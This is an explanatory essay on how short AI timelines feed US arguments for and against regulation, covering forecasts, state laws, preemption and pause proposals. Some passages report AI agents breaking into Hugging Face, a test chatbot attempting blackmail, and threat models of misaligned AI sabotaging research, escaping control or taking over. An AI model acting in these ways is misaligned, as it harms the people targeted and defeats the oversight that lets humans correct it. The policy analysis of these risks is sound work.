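# Short AI timelines as an argument for and against regulation

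## What short timelines are and how they enter policy arguments

An AI timeline is an estimate of when developers will build powerful AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Many researchers and companies call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People with short timelines expect powerful AI within a few years, roughly by 2030, while those with long timelines expect it, or its large effects on the economy and security, only decades from now.

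Short timelines have become a common premise in arguments about AI law, particularly in the United States, but people who share them often disagree about what the law should be. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years but opposes writing rules before people understand the technology better. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) quotes him saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, expects much faster progress within a year or two. In his Hinton Lectures, published as Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he concludes that developers should probably slow down now. Others with short timelines oppose state laws, licences and any delay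 because they want the United States to stay ahead of China.

### Three events with different dates

Much of the disagreement about dates arises because people are predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, separates three events. First, a system with a given capability exists, probably only inside the company that developed it. Later, companies build the capability into products and workflows that many people use. Later still, its effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

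The gaps between these events can be long or short. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

For a legislator, the difference determines when a rule has to be ready. A rule meant to keep thieves from copying a dangerous model does little good unless it is in force when the model first exists, which may be well before the public hears of it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want safety and security measures to follow the first event, while labour and education policy can wait for observed economic effects. They add that dangerous abilities in hacking or biology may appear before AGI on any definition, so the AGI date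 is not always the relevant one.

Forecasters divide the first event further. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of milestones. At the Automated Coder stage, a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. At the Superhuman AI Researcher stage, it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A higher milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, outperforms leading human experts at virtually every intellectual task, which more than meets the definition of powerful AI. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds a different kind of milestone, the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Anyone who believes in such a point has to time laws around it, and it could come before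 any of the effects that an economist would measure.

### The present spread of forecasts

Forecasts shifted sharply earlier in the autumn of 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had put Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder at mid-2028, down from late 2029. By November, the whole AI Futures team thought the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland's median for that milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027.

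The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, and Anthropic had let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff. They estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November.

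That large revision rests mainly on one assessment, which outsiders cannot fully check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of the conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the trend itself because data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply.

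Company leaders, like the AI Futures team, have shortened their timelines. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis's estimate moved from "five to 10 years" in December 2025 to "around 2030" in May and 2028 or 2029 in October, though other outlets give different figures for his earlier estimates. His colleague Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent in November, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI has a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker evidence about dates than a forecast because it carries no probability, but it shows what the company is trying to build.

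Broader groups give later dates. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, on criteria that Sarma and colleagues consider easier to meet than many definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls a panel of experts, has a median of 2050 under a demanding definition. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean review of AGI predictions, reports that the institute requires a system to surpass the top tenth of professionals in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The 2050 median also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

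| Who | What they date | Date | When they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (a target) | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Current in September 2026 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
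| Hassabis (Tom's Guide) | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
| Metaculus (Sarma and colleagues) | AGI, on the site's comparatively easy criteria | About 2033 | Early 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (Lee) | AGI, on the demanding definition above, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 |

The wording of a milestone can by itself move its predicted date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, was 2116. Some predictions don't define their milestone at all. The investor Nathan Benaich ended his *State of AI Report 2026* with the forecast "AGI 2027", and Lee asks how anyone will score it a year later.

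Recent history gives some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These were short-range forecasts, and nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of AGI itself.

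Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that investors and technology leaders promote a vaguely defined AGI because the promise attracts money, creates urgency and makes regulation look obsolete. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. This suggests that talk of an early date can also be a way to get governments to act. Both motives are reasons to ask for a definition and a probability before basing a law on a forecast, though neither makes the date wrong.

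### The instruments in dispute

Seven policy instruments come up again and again.

- Under a transparency duty, developers must by law publish safety plans, report incidents or disclose test results.
- In an audit, outside examiners check a company's safety practices and its claims about its models.
- Under licensing, a company needs a government's permission before it trains or releases certain models.
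- State laws are the AI rules that individual American states pass, with or without a federal statute on the same subject.
- Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law; under floor preemption, federal law overrides weaker state laws and lets stricter ones stand.
- A pause is a halt or deliberate slowing of frontier AI development, that is, of work on the most capable models of the day.
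- Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced AI chips, or the tools to make them, to other countries.

These policies do not form a scale from mild to strict. Preemption can remove rules as well as set them. Export controls target a foreign rival and do not limit what domestic developers can train, so a person can oppose licensing because of China and support export controls for the same reason.

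The word "moratorium" is especially confusing. Some people use it for a federal freeze on making or enforcing state AI laws, and others for a halt to AI development. The first removes obligations from AI companies and the second would stop their most important work, so a politician who "supports an AI moratorium" might hold either of two nearly opposite positions. Calling the freeze on laws a "state-law moratorium" and the halt to development a "pause" is clearer.

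### From a date to a policy

The claim "powerful AI is likely by 2028" is a prediction, and it does not by itself imply any policy recommendation. Reaching one requires further premises about what powerful AI would do, what laws would do, and which outcomes are worse. Here is a short argument for regulation with those premises written out.

1. Powerful AI is likely by 2028.
2. Without binding rules, powerful AI brings a serious risk of catastrophe, through misuse or through loss of human control.
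3. Companies in competition with one another will not reduce that risk enough of their own accord.
4. Legislatures and agencies need a long time to make rules work, so rules that are to be in force by 2028 must start now.
5. Lawmakers know enough today to write rules that would reduce the risk.
6. The harm that the rules prevent is greater than the harm they cause, including any ground lost to a rival country.

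Therefore, regulate now.

The argument against regulation begins in the same place.

1. Powerful AI is likely by 2028.
2. The country that builds it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals.
3. China is close enough behind the United States that a modest delay could let it get there first.
4. Regulation would slow American developers by that much and would not slow Chinese ones.
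5. A Chinese victory would be worse than the harms that regulation would prevent.

Therefore, do not regulate.

Supporters of regulation use the timeline as a deadline for lawmakers. Opponents use it to argue against even a few months of delay, because a few months matter more if advanced AI is two years away than if it is 25 years away. A person could accept both the risk of catastrophe and the decisive advantage, and would then have to judge which danger is greater and how much each rule changes it. The last premises of the two lists contradict each other on that judgment.

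Hassabis gives a different reason for his objection, which concerns the fifth premise in the case for regulation. He doubts that lawmakers know enough yet to write good rules. This objection does not depend on any claim about the race with China. It is also compatible with concern about safety. According to Free Press Journal, he warned at a summit in Dublin that the industry is heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise safety standards.

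Regulation can also mean very different policies. A duty to publish a safety plan may take up some of a company's staff time, while a pause stops the work altogether. The claim that regulation would make the United States lose its lead could therefore be true of a pause but not of a transparency duty. Similarly, if a risk is grave enough to justify a pause, it doesn't follow that any particular licensing scheme would reduce it.

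The argument that Lifland and colleagues make for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, depends on more than a short timeline. They start from a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They add that companies are not on track to align such a system, meaning to make its goals match what its developers intend, and that using a misaligned one to build its own successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They also argue that if American companies train the system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Opponents of regulation cite China as the reason to hurry, but if this last premise is right, hurrying would probably help China too.

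They also forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027 only "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and a pause would be such a slowdown. Anyone who cites the 2027 date to argue that a pause is pointless, because powerful AI is coming whatever governments do, ignores this condition and needs a separate argument that a pause would fail.

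## The case for binding rules before powerful AI arrives

The main argument for regulating early is that laws take years to make and powerful AI may arrive within that time, so lawmakers have to start before the dangers have fully appeared.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made this case in a June 2025 New York Times op-ed opposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate was then considering. He wrote that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years" and that in ten years "all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). He also argued that, without a federal plan, the moratorium would bring "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy to protect them (Senate Commerce Committee, *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*).

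Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objects even to a much shorter freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a Washington panel in December 2026, criticising a clause in a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The clause was in the bill's June draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since proposed floor preemption instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

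An estimate from METR, which a senator cited in a 2026 Senate speech in the Congressional Record, illustrates Fiefia's point. It holds that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, the length would double just over five times during the three-year freeze, so AI would end up handling tasks about 35 times as long as at the start. Longer tasks don't automatically mean greater danger, but state lawmakers would be dealing with very different products from the ones they knew when the freeze began.

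In September 2026, after a closed briefing for members of Congress, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, said that lawmakers had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), his reason was that many researchers now expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in "only a few years". He did not explain why lawmakers have only one year if the technology is a few years away. The time needed to make a law would account for the difference. If the technology is three years away and a law takes two, lawmakers have a year in which to begin.

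### How long recent laws have taken

Suppose safety audits have to be compulsory by the end of 2028. Illinois allowed about 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of its audit requirement, so on the same schedule a governor would have to sign by mid-2027. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, six months after the legislature passed it. With a similar delay, a legislature would have to finish drafting, hearings and bargaining and pass the audit bill by December 2026.

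| Law | Starting point | When the duty binds | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement powers, August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| California, SB 53 | Veto of its predecessor SB 1047, September 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 3 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | Passage, June 2025 | January 2027 | About 1 year 7 months |
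| Illinois, audit duty | Signature, July 2026 | January 2028 | About 1 year 6 months |

The European figure covers the whole process. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its duties on providers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them only a year after that. The American figures leave out the drafting. California's legislature first took up SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from large models, in February 2024, so the state took almost two years to go from a first bill to a first binding duty.

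California also shows how quickly a state can act once the bargaining is over. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January (New York Law Journal, 2025). The law mostly requires disclosure. Audit requirements take longer to introduce, partly because nobody has settled what an auditor should measure. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group and sat on the same panel as Fiefia, said that lawmakers have to define this first. Illinois will require disclosure to the state and protect whistleblowers from January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers use the extra year before audits begin to build their compliance programmes.

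New York took longer because its governor can negotiate after a bill passes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* dates the signature to 19 December 2025, but the signed text was not final. Governor Kathy Hochul had used chapter amendments, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes as a way to agree changes with the sponsors and legislative leaders. She signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The negotiations also changed the law's content. Caitlin Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP that the approved text reduced the duties on developers after pressure from the technology industry. Lawmakers who start early to meet a deadline therefore also have to allow for the law being weakened before it is final.

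Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the incident revived talks between the parties. But when Senator John Kennedy asked for quick passage of a bill to stop AI agents escaping human control, Senator Rand Paul blocked it with a single objection, according to SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds support in both parties for rules on frontier AI but expects divided government to leave their scope and timing uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), think states may move faster than Congress.

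### Setting the laws beside the forecasts

Neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, a privacy advocate on the panel, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. If Congress did pass one in December 2027 and gave developers three to 18 months to comply, as the states did, its requirements would take effect between March 2028 and June 2029.

That is too late if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts. By the group's estimates, AI that can automate all white-collar work could well exist before the first compulsory audit in Illinois. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, March 2028, falls at the very start of the federal window, and Hassabis's estimate of 2028 or 2029 falls partly inside it. Metaculus's forecast of 2033 leaves time for a law on the American pattern, but a process as long as the European one would have to start around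 the end of 2027. If the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of 2050 is right, lawmakers could start in the 2040s.

Amodei's op-ed pointed to mid-2027. A year later, in June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI is likely to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if current trends continue for another year or two, which gives mid-2027 to mid-2028. He contrasts this with the several years that Congress can take to act.

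The time it takes to make binding rules is a strong reason to hurry if powerful AI arrives between about 2028 and the early 2030s. If it arrives in 2027, a federal bill that starts now will probably come too late, and only existing laws or measures that need no new statute can help. This is one reason some people with the shortest timelines want a pause. The argument for hurrying can also hold if powerful AI arrives later. In remarks published by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, Representative Maxwell Frost feared that Congress would fail to set guardrails and that "we fast forward ten years, and the house is on fire".

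### The danger of legislating before the evidence

Legislators who start early know less about what they are regulating. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and it is hard to change. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI may be the clearest example of this Collingridge dilemma.

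The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures they take on limited evidence of risk may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them without any defence.

Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from Amodei himself. Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy, and he reports that fixed lists of requirements for future models tend to miss some of the largest risks, while requirements that matter little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because a law is much harder to revise than a company's own policy. The EU had a similar problem with its 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. Negotiators wrote the one that now applies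 only after ChatGPT appeared.

How much harm a rule does when it doesn't work as intended is disputed. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment. He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation, so applying it to AI relies on an analogy.

A short timeline makes waiting riskier, though it doesn't refute the objection. A government that waits for convincing evidence acts in time only if it can then draft a law and bring it into force before the danger arrives. If the danger comes decades after the evidence, waiting adds little risk. Amodei dates the convincing evidence to the first half of 2026 and expects powerful AI one or two years after that. On his dates, a law would have to take less than about two years, including drafting. California took nearly that long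 to impose much lighter duties than the ones he now wants.

In 2023 and 2024 he thought the nature of the risks was too unclear for detailed rules. In 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws, partly to gather evidence for better ones. By June 2026 he thought there was enough evidence. He mainly cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities, he argues, could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. He now wants government to be able to block the release of dangerous frontier models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

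Sceptics doubt both the evidence and the motive. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued in 2025 that his proposals would shield Anthropic from competition. It also quoted Matthew Mittelsteadt of the libertarian Cato Institute, who called an Anthropic test in which a chatbot tried blackmail "very contrived". The Hugging Face attack is harder to dismiss, because it hit a real company. The charge of self-interest is plausible, but Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, reached a similar conclusion about urgency.

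### Rules that lawmakers can correct

Lawmakers have several ways to act early and limit the harm from a mistake. One is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Ojanen and colleagues list sunset clauses among the methods for keeping a law adaptable. A sunset clause removes a bad rule but doesn't improve a weak one. Short timelines add another problem, because a three-year law passed in 2027 would expire in 2030, perhaps just as powerful AI arrived, and its renewal would depend on the same slow legislature.

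Delegated rulemaking avoids that problem. The legislature sets the goal, and an agency, or bodies it supervises, writes and revises the details. Amodei's proposal works this way. Outside evaluators would have to test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would license private evaluators or do the testing itself, and it could block a model only for those four dangers.

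The drawback is that an agency gets considerable power and has to know how to use it. Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism, and Butler asked whether existing federal agencies have the expertise. In 2024, Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts, who agreed that implementation and enforcement matter more to a law's durability than its technical details. Very few of them came from industry, and people there may see it differently. If the experts are right, the lead time also includes the months or years an agency needs to hire people who can test a model.

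A third method applies the rules only to the largest developers, so that a mistake in the rules affects few companies. The RAISE Act covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Trahan's House bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such limits also weaken Reason's charge that regulation protects established firms, because small competitors are exempt until they grow. However, better training methods could let a developer build an equally dangerous model below the computing threshold.

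### Which rules to start now

Rules take time to put in place, which is a good reason to start on them now but not a reason to choose any particular rule. Amodei used the same reasoning to ask for transparency in 2025 and for power to block releases in 2026. He still opposes going straight to the stricter controls he thinks may become necessary later, because lawmakers cannot yet design them well.

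Others who want action soon favor quite different policies. Hinton wants development to slow down. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and let states handle deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online. Semafor reports that OpenAI has asked Congress for national safety regulation, while Senator Bernie Sanders plans a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

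Lead time can even be a reason to loosen rules. Amodei says new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through American or European regulators, and he expects AI to produce far more candidates than the agencies can process. He therefore wants the agencies to start writing standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments, so that approvals can speed up when the simulations work.

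## The case for pausing frontier development, and the reply that it is too late

Starting work on a law early helps only if the law can come into force before the technology arrives. If it can't, the remaining option is to delay the technology. People who want to pause frontier development argue that safety research and public institutions already can't be ready in time.

Suppose developers working at full speed will build powerful AI in T years, while researchers and regulators need S years to make it safe and put rules in force. If S is smaller than T, starting now is enough. If S is larger, developers have to slow down by at least the shortfall, S − T. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in mid-2027 and a federal law starts to bind companies between March 2028 and June 2029, the shortfall is nine months to two years. That counts only the time needed for the law, and researchers could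 need much longer to learn how to control such a system.

A shorter timeline makes the shortfall larger, so it calls for a longer pause, but it also leaves less time to arrange one. Much of the debate about pausing is over which of these matters more.

### What people have asked for

Over a thousand business leaders and researchers signed an open letter in March 2023, among them Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They called on AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. No leading company paused.

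The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised that letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories wanted to prohibit only superintelligence, which would leave companies free to keep improving ordinary frontier models.

According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were requesting the ability to slow down, so people who disagree about whether to slow down today could all sign the letter.

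Amodei went further that September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. The time at stake is "an extra year or two", roughly the shortfall calculated above.

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on less capable systems. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Trahan's House bill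 and about as much as outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, so the pause would begin near the limit proposed in the 2023 letter.

| Proposal | What would stop | When it would start | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At once | After six months or more |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | At once | When scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it |
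| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Left open | Left open |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Development of systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | At once | When a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and has set clear rules |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | At once | Only if Congress repeals it |

Sanders and Casar's pause would end once an administrative condition was met, so a president could end it within months by appointing staff quickly and issuing lax rules, even if no one had learned to control advanced AI, or prolong it indefinitely by leaving posts empty. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, which is a form of licensing.

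According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, company decision-makers and others who recklessly break the proposed law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property and lose their authorisation to operate. The bill's sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The scope of the permanent ban is less settled. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The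 summary's wording would permanently outlaw powerful AI that only matches skilled people, while the press release's wording might allow a company with a charter to build it. Both versions also ban any system able to disempower humanity. ControlAI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, praised this test because it doesn't require lawmakers to predict how such a system would work, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. Caleb Max, who heads an industry group that favours business-friendly AI laws, objected that some executives could say they have already passed the bill's threshold, which would make it a ban on AI in practice.

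Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, Common Dreams reports in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill's threshold is broader than this goal, because the pause would also stop a company from training a drug discovery model with 10^25 operations, even if human engineers did all the research.

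Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called banning AI advances "a profound mistake" in an ITIF statement (2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. His objection is strongest against the permanent ban, which would give up whatever only superintelligence could provide. A one-year pause would delay new benefits by about a year, and companies could keep selling existing models if the rules stopped only development.

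### Who stops, and on what condition

The bill would require American companies to pause whatever their rivals did and whatever their own tests showed. The companies' own promises to pause depended on the level of risk. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause whenever its ability to build larger models outran its safety procedures. Meta and OpenAI later promised to stop if a model reached a critical level of risk that they could not reduce. Sanders quoted these promises in a letter asking all three to pause, according to TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development*. By then Anthropic had changed its policy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The main reason to put the condition into law is that a company can withdraw its promise just when keeping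 it would be a disadvantage.

Other offers to pause depend on what competitors do. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Altman had written in 2023 that the leading developers needed "some degree of coordination", a remark that also appears in the findings of S. 4214, a bill before the U.S. Congress to halt the construction of AI data centres. They have good reason to set this condition, because a company that stops alone loses customers and staff to the rest. But if every company sets it, none will stop first. A national law could solve this problem within one country by stopping all the companies at once, but a pause across countries would require governments to agree.

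A legislature could also pass a pause now that takes effect only when AI reaches a measured capability. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing is worthwhile at roughly the Automated Coder stage, for which its members' median dates range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about starting today. Some think it would clearly do good, and others think it would make little difference or help slightly. They also see risks in waiting, because a government may change its mind, or companies may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the chosen one.

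The AI Futures Project estimates that a domestic pause can gain at most about a year, because a longer one would cost the United States its lead. An international pause could gain years or even decades, but at least one other government would have to agree to it. It would also have to be stable, because idle chips can build up during a long halt and would allow a very fast jump in capabilities if the agreement collapsed.

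### How a pause on American companies could work

The AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow the country's AI companies. It drew them up in less than a week and calls them tentative. It would start with the simplest, which it sees as a stopgap. The government would require companies to spend all their computing power running existing models for outside customers. The companies would keep earning money but could not train new models. They could still cheat a little by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

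A longer-lasting version would divide each company's computing power. A company with 100,000 chips would have to use at least 70,000 to serve customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving 5,000 for making models more capable. Safety research often yields discoveries that also improve capabilities, so the group assumes it would add the equivalent of another 5,000 chips to capabilities work. The company would also have to promise not to buy data generated by other firms' AI or train on its customers' data, because otherwise the 70,000 chips could produce training material.

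Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the group would make companies publish their safety research. A company that used its safety chips to find a better training method would pay the whole cost and then have to share the method with every competitor. But companies would keep their best methods out of any research they had to publish, which could make the safety work less relevant to their real models. The group would therefore begin with a requirement of about 5 percent and raise it as auditors learned what to exempt.

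Instead of dividing the chips, the government could limit which models may help with AI research. The group suggests allowing only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. An advanced system would then be on sale to the public before it could work on its successors, which would give outsiders time to find problems and delay any chance for it to sabotage research or pass its goals on to the next model. The rule would also be a small burden if AI turned out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt a rapid takeoff have less reason to oppose it.

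Under the most ambitious version, independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to a catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below a limit. In the group's example, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of leading to an irreversible AI takeover. The group thinks safety rules might reduce that to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China, which corresponds to a limit of about 1 percent a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 percent. The group admits that this is enormous by the standards of aviation, where the American regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The inputs are rough judgements, so the calculation is mainly an illustration of how a limit could work.

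A risk ceiling would reward companies for choosing safer designs, which a rule on chips doesn't do. But it would also give assessors and officials a lot of discretion, and a government could use a high risk score to punish a company it disliked. A chip quota would apply to every company equally, and violations would be easier to prove.

### Whether slowing America also slows China

The AI Futures Project argues that an American pause would also slow Chinese companies, because they rely partly on American work. They train their own systems on the outputs of stronger American models, a practice called distillation, and they use or steal algorithms that American researchers discovered. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The group puts the American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the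 United States halted.

The gap between these estimates depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying American work. If Chinese companies could keep up their pace without American help, they would catch up in four to eight months, and a year-long pause would put them ahead. If they depend heavily on copying, they might slow sharply as they reached the American frontier. The group adds that the United States could resume at full speed if China came close. That would require officials to measure Chinese progress accurately and act quickly.

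The group's argument is stronger because American companies' current security probably could not stop China from stealing a superhuman system. If companies concentrated on security during a pause, the United States could therefore have a larger lead when the lead matters most. The argument fails if companies neglect security during the pause.

### The reply that it is too late

Someone can agree that safety work lags behind the technology and still think it is too late to pause. Companies have released capable models that anyone can download and modify, and nobody can recall them. Published papers describe methods for building better ones, and thousands of researchers know them. Developers in China and elsewhere will carry on if American companies stop, and inspectors cannot see what happens in their data centres. Congress would also need a year or more to pass a pause, and the systems it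 was supposed to prevent may exist by then. The pause would then restrain only the developers most willing to obey it, and someone less careful would build the dangerous system.

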